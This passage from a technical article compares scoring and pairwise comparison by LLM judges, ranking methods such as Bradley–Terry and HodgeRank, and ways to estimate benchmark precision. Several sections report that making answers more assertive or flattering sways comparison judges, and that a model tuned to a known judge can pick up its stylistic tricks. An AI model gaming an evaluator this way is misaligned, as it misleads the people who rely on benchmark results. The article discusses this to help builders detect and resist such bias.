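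The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The easy pairs raise the recovery rates, so 61.2% overstates what comparison would achieve on ordinary pairs. But they probably don't explain the gap between the two protocols, because scoring also does well on such pairs. In the main benchmark, GPT-5's scores put 98.2% of the easy pairs in the correct order, excluding ties.

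The advantage was less reliable when the judge had to choose between four responses. In one test, Landesberg counted each response's wins in the comparisons already collected, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But only 0.02% of the prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. In a stricter test that covered every pair, comparison did worse than scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scoring | Recovery, comparing | Tokens used, comparing relative to scoring |
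|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

These samples are too small to establish that scoring is better. GPT-5's scores also recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main benchmark. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the two tests must differ in some other important way. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an advantage on pairs will carry over to larger sets.

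Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. The share of correct choices rose from 48.4% to 51.4%, a small gain that may be partly due to chance. Rescoring only the two leading responses, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

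### Small differences that have nothing to do with quality

Direct comparison makes small differences visible, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using MT-Bench answers and four open judges from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told it to keep the facts and even the mistakes.

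The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% when the judge scored each answer separately. The three styles had almost the same effect. Position bias can't explain the difference, because the researchers combined the probabilities from both answer orders.

Some of these changes may not be errors, because style can legitimately affect the quality of an open-ended answer. The test also didn't subtract changes that would have occurred without a rewrite. Coarse scores could look robust just because a small change in style doesn't move them to another mark.

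In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". When two answers both followed every rule, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the judge's only task was to check the rules. The researchers then took pairs in which one answer broke one or two rules and made that answer more assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, while scoring stayed about as accurate as before. So the scores still reflected real differences between answers, at least those as clear as a broken rule.

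The effect can also change a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked of six models and made their answers more assertive. Those models rose considerably under direct comparison and less under scoring. But the steadier ranking wasn't necessarily better, since scoring placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that whether scoring or direct comparison works better depends on the data. They used two ordinary datasets and an adversarial one, LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. One LLMBar instruction asks for a single illustration of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the other lists uses in medicine, finance and transport. Each cell in the table gives two figures,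 the judge's accuracy with scoring followed by its accuracy with direct comparison.

| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | RewardBench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% | 51.5% / 60.7% | 75.7% / 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% / 68.0% | 61.7% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% | 54.6% / 67.9% | 88.5% / 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% | 52.3% / 69.4% | 90.2% / 93.9% |

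Comparison was more accurate than scoring on ordinary pairs but less accurate on adversarial ones. On MT-Bench, scoring was at a disadvantage because the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tied. On RewardBench, the researchers used expected scores, which rarely tie, and comparison still did better. Comparison's disadvantage on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to two with GPT-4o, so using a stronger judge may largely avoid this problem.

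Jeong and colleagues examined 100 incorrect comparisons by hand and found that in 64 of them, the judge's explanation correctly described the weakness of the worse answer, even though the judge chose that answer. This finding led to PREPAIR, a hybrid method in which the judge analyses each answer separately, then compares the two using both analyses. On LLMBar, PREPAIR raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. The analyses can be reused when the same answer appears in several comparisons, which reduces the extra computation.

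### Whether a close comparison detects a real difference

Yagubyan argues that direct comparison can lead judges to report differences that don't exist. In the experiment with 29 pairs of strong answers, two judges also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither judge gave one model's answers significantly higher scores across all the questions. Yet when comparing the answers directly, both judges usually named a winner, and on 28% of the questions more than a fifth of the runs differed from the most common verdict.

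However, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to show a difference. The significance test also measured whether one model's answers were better overall. If each model wrote the better answer to half the questions, the test would show no significant difference, even if every pair had a clear winner.

The published figures suggest that many of the small gaps were real. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two 50-run averages has a standard error of about 0.12. Random variation alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points, and the observed gaps were two and almost four times as large.

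Yagubyan also describes the comparisons as forced choices, although the judges could declare a tie. The experiment still shows that when a judge names a winner, the difference isn't necessarily large. It can't show whether the preferences were wrong, because it had no outside reference to check them against.

Direct comparison may respond to small differences of any kind, which would reconcile the results with outside references. In ordinary pairs, such differences often reflect quality, so comparison could identify the better response in most of GPT-5's tied pairs. When someone makes a worse answer more attractive, the same sensitivity leads the judge to choose it.

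### How the choice affects a ranking of models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that used both comparison and scoring to judge the same responses. In it, 15 models proposed hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as possible causes of a server failure given fragments of its logs. The 988 cases cover six fields, including biomedicine, finance and accident investigation. A judge compared two models' hypotheses in both orders on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It also scored each model's hypotheses separately from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria, including breadth and grounding in the evidence.

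The comparisons spread the models widely, with win rates from 9.2% to 71.4%, but within each field the models' average scores were all less than one point apart. The two protocols also ranked some models differently.

A wider spread doesn't prove that a measurement is better. The models' ratings from the comparisons ranged from about 1,290 to 1,654, a spread of 364 points. Dividing that by the spread of the scores would not measure how much scoring compresses the differences, because rating points describe the odds of winning, while scores describe positions on a rubric. Multiplying every rating by ten would make this ratio ten times as large without changing any verdict.

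A fair test divides the gap between two models by its standard error under the same protocol. A gap of 0.10 on the five-point scale with a standard error of 0.02 is clear, unlike a gap of 20 rating points with a standard error of 15. Comparisons spread the models widely but still left the top two almost level, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,654.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,652.7. Agreement with people is better evidence for a method than spread, and Zhong and colleagues report that the ranking from comparisons agreed strongly with expert judgment.

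Within-prompt correlation also matters for ranking models. When every model answers the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all the scores and has little effect on the order. Landesberg's suggestion that correlation across all prompts can be adequate for ranking is therefore too generous in this case. But a ranking averages over many prompts, so a judge can rank models with a weaker within-prompt correlation than it needs to choose between answers to one prompt.

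### Matching the protocol to the purpose

A builder needs scores to check whether responses meet a minimum standard. A win rate of 71% depends on the competitors, so a bad model could reach it against worse ones. Scores are also useful for tracking quality over time, provided the judge, prompt and scale stay the same. If the scores crowd near the top, comparing each new response with a stored response from an earlier release can reveal smaller changes. That comparison shows whether the product has improved, but not whether it meets the minimum standard.

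To choose the best answer to one prompt, a builder can sensibly start by calculating expected scores, then compare only the leading answers whose scores are close. With four answers and two close leaders, this takes four calls for scoring and two for comparing the leaders in both orders, half the 12 needed to compare every pair this way. Before adopting this method, the builder should test it on prompts for which people have already picked the best answer. Each prompt should have as many candidate answers as in the real task, and the candidates should be about as similar to one another. Landesberg found that adding deliberately bad answers to the main benchmark raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

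Scoring is the cheaper way to start ranking models, and it is often enough when the models differ clearly and their scores don't cluster near the top of the scale. Direct comparison is more useful for models with close scores. If comparing every pair would cost too much, a builder can compare only neighbours in the ranking. If scoring and comparison put two neighbours in opposite orders, the builder shouldn't rank either one higher without further evidence, such as a sample of human judgments.

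Direct comparison calls for more caution when someone has a reason to manipulate the data. Developers may tune a model's style to a known judge, and a model trained on a judge's preferences can learn the same stylistic tricks. Scoring each answer separately on specific, checkable criteria is safer, and software should check whatever it can, such as length or format. If the answers are too close to score and must be compared, the builder can have the judge analyse each one separately first. A rewriting test like the one by Tripathi and colleagues will show how vulnerable the benchmark is to changes in style. The builder makes a sample of losing answers more assertive without changing their content, measures how often the judge's verdict changes, and subtracts how often it changes when the judge sees the original answers a second time.

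## Turning verdicts into a ranking

A benchmark that compares responses directly collects hundreds of verdicts for each pair of models, and its builder has to turn them into a single ranking. Suppose a judge compares four models, A to D, on the same prompts and sees each pair of responses in both orders. Each cell in the table shows how often the row model beats the column model.

| Model | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Total |
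|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.81 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | – | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | – | 1.02 |

A benchmark with C as its baseline would use only the "vs C" column, where B (0.65) ranks above A (0.60). With D as the baseline, A (0.70) ranks above B (0.68). A round robin adds up each row, and A finishes 0.01 ahead.

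These results contain no cycle, because A beats the other three models, B beats C and D, and C beats D. A ranking can therefore depend on the baseline even when there are no cycles.

### How a consistent judge can produce different rankings

The choice of baseline can change the ranking even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose model X's answers deserve a 9 on half the prompts and a 3 on the rest, while model Y's deserve a 6 on all of them. Against a baseline that always deserves a 5, Y wins every comparison and X wins half. Against a baseline that always deserves a 7, X still wins half and Y wins none. A win rate measures how often a model beats the baseline, but not by how much, so a model with consistent quality can gain or lose a lot when the baseline changes.

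Win rates can form a cycle even when every verdict is correct. The answers about autumn leaves could form one because each criterion ranked them differently. A cycle can also form when the correct order differs from prompt to prompt.

In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) took ten judges' scores on Arena-Hard questions and counted which of two models scored higher on each question. Scores can't form a cycle on a single question, but when the researchers combined five questions at a time for seven models of similar strength, the majority results contained a cycle in 34.7% of 3,600 cases. Chance probably accounts for many of these cycles, since five questions are very few. Even so, they show that a cycle among models' win rates doesn't prove that the judge contradicts itself on individual prompts.

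### How much the baseline matters in practice

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place. The rankings differed even though the average win rates contained no cycle.

Counting unchanged ranks makes small differences look large, because a single swap changes two ranks. Some swaps would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge. The models' win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard run from 5.8% to 57.5%, so neighbours are 2.7 points apart on average, while a win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The figures don't show how many of the rank changes go beyond what this sampling error would produce.

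Xu and colleagues illustrate the inconsistency with three models. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

If the verdicts were independent wins and losses, each of these rates would have a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. The gap between the observed and predicted rates depends on all three, so its standard error would be about 2.7 points. The four-point gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce, especially in an example picked from 1,140 sets of three models. The true standard error may be smaller, because the three rates share prompts and responses and the judge's probabilities vary less than wins and losses. Resampling whole prompts would give a better estimate.

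A larger study by Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, shows which baselines work badly. They used each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They also had each of five judges compare every pair of models, then measured how closely each baseline's ranking matched the ranking from all pairs. The table shows some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The second column is calculated from tau, assuming no ties.

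| Baseline | Pairs in a different order, out of 231 | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 21 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts helped little in ranking the others. If a baseline beats 90% of the other models on a prompt, a simple win or loss separates only 2×0.9×0.1 = 18% of the pairs of those models, compared with 50% if it beats half of them. Verdicts that record the degree of preference, such as a slight or a clear win, can separate more.

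Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline from the middle of the ranking and find that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The paper's table gives a gap of 0.26 between the best and worst agreement with human voters, although its text gives 0.19. The all-pairs ranking comes from the same judge, so agreement with it measures how much the shortcut changes the ranking, not whether the ranking is right.

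### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each model a strength s and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

1/(1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beats B in 52 of 100 comparisons, that pair contributes P(A beats B)⁵² × P(B beats A)⁴⁸ to the likelihood, and the full likelihood is the product over all pairs. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the probabilities, so the software usually makes the strengths sum to zero.

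At the best fit, each model's predicted win total equals its observed total. In the example, A's predicted win rates against B, C and D must add up to 1.82. The strengths that meet this condition for all four models are 0.334 for A, 0.323 for B, −0.154 for C and −0.503 for D. Leaderboards often multiply strengths by about 174 to convert them to Elo points, the scale used in chess. On that scale, A is 145 points above D.

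When every pair of models is compared the same number of times, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks them by total wins, so it adds a scale but doesn't change the order. If the fit rates A above B, it gives A a better chance than B against every other model and a more than 50% chance against B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. The predicted totals equal the observed ones, so A also won more comparisons than B.

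The fit changes the order when models have faced different opponents, because a win over a strong model then counts for more. But it can't make up for missing comparisons. If every model has faced only one baseline, as in Arena-Hard, the fit reproduces each win rate exactly and leaves the order unchanged. With C as the baseline in the example, the fit implies that B would beat A 55% of the time. B actually wins 48%, but the comparisons with C can't show this.

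The model only allows wins and losses, so a tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The Davidson model instead includes a parameter ν for ties. Two equally strong models then tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is one third if ν is 1.

The fit can also use the judge's probabilities instead of counting each verdict as a whole win. When Xu and colleagues did this, tau with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.663 to 0.684, which means the two rankings agreed on two more of the 190 pairs of models.

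### Checking what the strengths can't represent

The fit always returns strengths, whether or not they describe the verdicts well. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Each model's two win rates add up to 1.0, so the fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. It would return the same strengths for three models that the judge can't tell apart. The cycle shows up only in the differences between the observed and predicted win rates, which are ten percentage points for every pair.

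The table shows these differences for the four models in the main example.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.0% | 50.3% | +1.7 |
| A over C | 60.0% | 62.0% | −2.0 |
| A over D | 70.0% | 69.8% | +0.2 |
| B over C | 65.0% | 61.7% | +3.3 |
| B over D | 68.0% | 69.6% | −1.6 |
| C over D | 60.0% | 58.7% | +1.3 |

Against C, B does 3.3 points better than the strengths predict and A does 2.0 points worse, so B comes out ahead when C is the baseline.

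Whether such differences matter depends on the number of prompts. With 805 independent verdicts per pair, a chi-square test on all six differences gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance could plausibly explain them. With only 100 verdicts per pair, chance would easily explain differences of the same size.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, add a test on new data. They fit the strengths to some prompts, then predict the verdicts on others in two ways, from the strengths and from each pair's own earlier win rate. If the pair's own rate predicts better, the differences are repeatable and the single strengths miss something real. In their data, from 20 models on eight kinds of MT-Bench question, the strengths predicted slightly better on average, so most of what the strengths left out was noise. With GPT-5 as the judge,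 however, at least two of their four checks raised a warning for two of the eight kinds of question.

Another method, HodgeRank, measures how much of the results a ranking can explain. According to Pokharel and colleagues, it splits pairwise results into a part that fits a ranking, a part made up of local cycles, and a part made up of larger cycles that can't be resolved locally. The last part is zero when every pair has been compared.

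In the example, the split starts from each model's lead over 50%, such as +15 points for B over C. A model's rating is the sum of its leads divided by four, the number of models. This gives A 8 points, B 7.75, C −3.75 and D −12. The ratings put B 11.5 points ahead of C, so the remaining 3.5 points of B's lead are cyclic. Across all six pairs, the cyclic part makes up 2% of the sum of squared leads, compared with 100% for the pure 60% cycle.

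HodgeRank assumes that leads add up, so A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. It keeps the cyclic part of the verdicts separate for inspection, but a published ranking leaves that part out. When every pair is compared the same number of times, the ranking again follows total wins.

### What a round robin gains, and a cheaper schedule

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a round robin and a Bradley–Terry fit. Added to Dubois and colleagues' length correction, this raised tau with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%, which puts about four more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the human ranking. The length correction had itself raised tau from 63.2% on the original AlpacaEval results to 82.1%, or about 18 pairs. Correcting for this known bias therefore helped more than four times as much as the round robin and needed no extra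 comparisons.

The round robin compares each model with 19 opponents instead of one, which takes 190 comparisons instead of 19, each over all 805 prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more data, and the published comparison doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding a single baseline. The Bradley–Terry fit can't be the cause, because in a complete round robin it ranks models by total wins.

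To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues developed a schedule called SWIM, which works somewhat like a binary search. A new model first faces a random model that is already ranked. The software estimates the new model's strength from the result and picks the closest opponent it hasn't faced yet. It updates the estimate after each comparison and stops after about log₂ M of them, where M is the number of ranked models. Adding a model to a list of 16 takes four comparisons instead of 16. By the published procedure, building a full list of 20 models takes 65 comparisons instead of 190.

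SWIM and the full round robin agreed with the human ranking about equally well. SWIM mostly compares models of similar strength, where extra data help most. But the judge also contradicts itself most often on those models, and leaving out other pairs makes the fit harder to check. Because models face different opponents, ranking them by total wins would be unfair, so the Bradley–Terry fit is essential.

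### Reversing as few verdicts as possible

If the majority verdicts form a cycle, any ranking contradicts at least one of them. One option is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, in which each verdict is an arrow from the winner to the loser and the goal is to find the smallest set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle.

This method assumes that errors are rare and that every verdict deserves equal trust. It ignores the size of each win, so a 52% win counts as much as a 90% win. Reversing any one verdict breaks a cycle of three, so the number of reversals alone doesn't determine which of the three resulting orders to use.

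Weighting each verdict by its strength can settle the choice. The weight is the log-odds of the win rate, which is 0 for an even result and grows as the win becomes clearer. If the verdicts are independent, the order with the best weighted total is also the most probable one. In a four-item example by Liu and colleagues, the order A, B, D, C contradicts only one of six verdicts, but that verdict, C over A, is the strongest, with a weight of 25. The order C, A, B, D contradicts two verdicts, but their weights are only 5 and 6, so it fits the evidence much better. With or without weights, an exact search is slow for long lists because its time more than doubles with each added item. For 18 items, it took Liu and colleagues less than half a second.

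Removing a contradiction can also add errors. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to A. Reversing that verdict removes the cycle and corrects the mistake. Reversing the preference for A over B also removes the cycle, but gives the order B, C, A, in which two of the three pairs are wrong. This fits the mixed results that Gupta and Kumar got with the method.

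### Models that can represent cycles

Liu and colleagues describe the cycles with a formula that gives each model two numbers, x and y, instead of a single strength. It sets the log-odds of i beating j at x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j. If every y is 1, this becomes the difference of two strengths, x_i − x_j, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Three models whose points (x, y) are spaced evenly around a circle can reproduce the pure 60% cycle exactly.

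Liu and colleagues developed a fast method for finding the most probable order under this formula and tested it on their 3,600 sets of seven models. Where the majority results contained a cycle, the method's orders fell short of the best possible fit by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.099 for ranking by total log-odds. Across all sets, however, ranking models by how many opponents each one beat did slightly better. The test measured how well each order fit the verdicts that produced it, so it doesn't show whether the order is closer to human judgment.

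Two other proposals add a cyclic term to the usual difference in strength. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this to model the preferences used in training language models. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) includes the HodgeRank decomposition in a statistical model of pairwise results.

Richer formulas assume that the cycles are stable enough to be worth predicting. They are useful for predicting which of two models the judge would prefer, but a benchmark that publishes a single list discards the information about cycles. With few prompts, the extra numbers may also describe noise, so the test on new prompts is especially important.

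### Removing contradictory training data

Judges often learn from the verdicts of larger judges and may pick up their contradictions. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by filtering the training data. Qwen2.5-Max compared 14 models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts, judging each pair in both orders. For each prompt, the filter finds groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any response to any other. It ranks the responses in each group by number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that agree with that ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

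Yu and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the filtered verdicts and another on the unfiltered ones, and tested both on responses from seven other models. Filtering lowered the share of responses in a contradictory group from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing 20% of the data at random had little effect, so the drop depended on which verdicts were removed.

These shares are much higher than the rates for sets of three because one verdict can put many responses in the same group. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven end up in one group, although only five of the 35 sets of three contain a cycle.

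Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of roughly four questions out of the 650 or so in the human data. The filter treats the response with more wins within a group as better, so it can't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards long responses. As described, it also drops many verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, so part of the improvement in consistency may come from reduced position bias.

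### Dropping the prompts with the most cycles

Huang and colleagues filter the benchmark instead of the judge. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, and a judge compared 20 models on all five versions. Each version gives a set of 190 verdicts, one for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues counted the cycles of three and four models in each set. In each category, they kept the half of the sets with the fewest cycles and ranked the models using samples from that half.

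The table shows the average distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking. It is 0 for the same order and 1 for the reverse.

| Sets of verdicts used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All versions, no filter | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Fewest cycles, at most two versions per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Filtering reduced the distance for both judges. But when Huang and colleagues limited the filter to two versions of each question (last row), the benefit vanished for GPT-5 and roughly halved for M-Prometheus. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from dropping whole questions, not from picking the clearest version of each one. With GPT-5 as the judge, filtering also made the ranking worse for humanities questions, raising the distance from 0.044 to 0.061.

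The method assumes that cycles reveal unreliable verdicts. Huang and colleagues found that sets with more cycles did tend to give rankings further from the human one. But cycles are also common when responses are close in quality, so the filter discards many of the questions on which the models perform similarly. The remaining questions may favour models that do well when there is an obvious winner. A builder who uses such a filter should publish the removed questions and the unfiltered ranking.

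### Combining several judges

Combining several judges into a jury helps if they make different mistakes. The usual method averages their verdicts, which gives every judge equal weight. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much weight each judge should get, without using human labels.

The BT-σ method divides the difference in strength between two responses by a number σ for each judge before converting it to a probability. Suppose two responses differ in strength by 1. A judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer the stronger one with probability 88%, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 62%. The fit estimates the strengths and every judge's σ together. A judge whose probabilities don't follow the common ranking gets a large σ and has less influence on the result.

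Qian and colleagues tested this with eight small open models on 100 news articles, each with 16 summaries. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average probability, eight judges | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry, eight judges with equal weight | 0.494 |
| BT-σ, eight judges | 0.505 |
| Bradley–Terry, best single judge (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.504 |

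Weighting the judges added only 0.011. The larger gain, from 0.452 to 0.494, probably came from reducing position bias, since the Bradley–Terry fits used probabilities averaged over both orders of each pair, while the simple average, as the paper defines it, used only one. Qian and colleagues credit the global ranking that the Bradley–Terry model imposes, but that can't explain the gain. The judges compared every pair, so a fit to their probabilities must rank the summaries by total probability, just as averaging does.

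The weighted jury was no better than its best member, but a builder without human labels wouldn't know which judge is best. With a jury, the builder doesn't have to guess, and the weights reduce the influence of a very poor judge such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose correlation was 0.16.

Discarding individual judges' probabilities and counting only the winners sometimes helped when those probabilities were inconsistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation from 0.424 to 0.446. For the whole jury with equal weights, it lowered the correlation from 0.494 to 0.473, probably because the judges' errors had already partly cancelled out.

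BT-σ's weights follow consistency more closely than accuracy. Across the eight judges, the estimated reliability, 1/σ, had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores. The more consistent judges in this group also tended to be more accurate, but a judge with a consistent bias could get a high weight too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the jury shares such a bias, the method can't distinguish a biased majority from a correct one. Before relying on the weights, a builder should have people judge a sample of the pairs, including some on which the whole jury agrees, and check that the judges with the most weight are also the most accurate.

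## Stating how precise the ranking is

A weighted jury's ranked list still doesn't show whether one model leads another by ten points or by a tenth of a point. Suppose Model A wins 64% of 500 comparisons with a baseline and Model B wins 61%. Whether A should rank above B depends on how much those percentages would change with different prompts, another run of the judge, reworded instructions or a different judge.

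### What more prompts and more runs reduce

A model's result on one prompt in one run is its long-run average plus two random deviations. The prompt's deviation is the same in every run and has variance σ²_prompt. The judge's deviation is new in each run and has variance σ²_judge. Averaging R runs divides only the judge's part by R, which leaves a variance of σ²_prompt + σ²_judge/R for each prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts then divides the whole sum by n:

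variance of the mean = (σ²_prompt + σ²_judge/R)/n

The standard error is the square root of this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split for random variation in the models' own answers.

For example, σ²_prompt = 0.20 and σ²_judge = 0.03 add up to 0.23, the variance of a win-or-loss result for a model that wins 64% of the time (0.64 × 0.36). Without ties, σ²_judge is half the mean flip rate, so a builder can calculate it from the flip rate. A variance of 0.03 corresponds to a flip rate of 6%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If some flips are between a win and a tie, σ²_judge is less than half the mean flip rate.

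| Prompts | Runs | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.0214 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.0201 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0152 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.0068 |

Ten runs take ten times as many verdicts as one run and cut the standard error by 6%. Even unlimited runs would only bring it down to 0.0200. Doubling the number of prompts takes twice as many verdicts and cuts the standard error by 29%.

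A new prompt costs more than another run because someone has to write it and every model has to answer it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives a formula for the best number of runs per prompt. In this notation, it is √(σ²_judge/σ²_prompt × cost of a prompt/cost of a run). With the example's variance ratio of 0.15, if a prompt costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number is √(0.15 × 20), or about 1.7 runs. Five runs would be best only if a prompt cost about 167 times as much as a run.

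That study ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by 2% to 23% (median 14%). The variation came from the models' own programs, but the same arithmetic applies to variation from a judge. The study concludes that the main reason to repeat is to measure the two variances, which a builder can do by re-running a sample of the prompts.

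### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A model's rank depends on its lead over its neighbours, so the relevant standard error is that of a difference. Because both models answer the same prompts, they share much of the variation between prompts, and that part cancels in the difference. If the two models have equal variances and their prompt deviations have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = (2(1−ρ)σ²_prompt + 2σ²_judge/R)/n

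With ρ = 0.6, the prompt part of the variance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.16 and the judge part is 0.06 for a single run. Over 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.22/500) = 0.021. Someone who ignored the pairing would get 0.030 and declare too many ties.

Pairing doesn't cancel the judge's random variation, because the judge assesses each model in a separate call. The judge's share of the variance therefore rises from 13% for a single model to 27% for the difference between two models. Averaging ten judge runs cuts the standard error of the difference by 13%, compared with 6% for a single model. Doubling the number of prompts still cuts the standard error by 29%.

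Model A's three-point lead is 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The lead would have to be about 4.1 points to pass a two-sided test at the 95% level. For a one-point lead to pass, the benchmark would need about 8,500 prompts.

### What neither reduces

| Source of uncertainty | More prompts | More judge runs | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of prompts | Reduce it | No effect | – |
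| Judge's random variation | Reduce it | Reduce it | Expected scores |
| Random variation in the models' answers | Reduce it | No effect | Several answers per prompt |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Reduce only effects that differ between prompts | No effect | Several wordings |
| Choice of judge | Reduce only effects that differ between prompts | No effect | Several judges |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats equivalent wordings, like prompts and runs, as a random sample, so their effect shrinks with averaging. It recommends either averaging over several designs that differ in judge model, temperature and scoring method, or reporting how much the result changes between them.

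These effects can be much larger than the random variation. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of how well models use software tools, Qwen3-32B assessed the output of Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while running it at three different temperatures changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. The effect of the format varied across pairings of judge and model, and on hard queries it even changed direction, so a builder can't reuse a correction from another benchmark.

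*MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges from different developers on the same 200 items per metric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 between judges and 0.043 to 0.054 between runs of one judge.

Re-running the judge on stored answers also doesn't measure how much the answers themselves vary. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of responses from each of three systems. New responses added 1.6 times as much variance as new judge runs for Claude, 2.0 times as much for Gemini and 3.1 times as much for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These ratios are rough because each system had only three sets of responses and the benchmark's use of a panel of judges keeps the judge's share of the variance low. A standard error calculated across prompts does include the variation in answers, since each prompt has its own randomly generated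 answer.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

The formulas above apply to simple averages. A bootstrap also works for length-corrected win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths, because it estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and recalculating the result. Ayyagari used a paired hierarchical version, which resamples prompts first and judge runs within them. For two neighbours in a ranking based on 500 prompts and ten runs, it works as follows:

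1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
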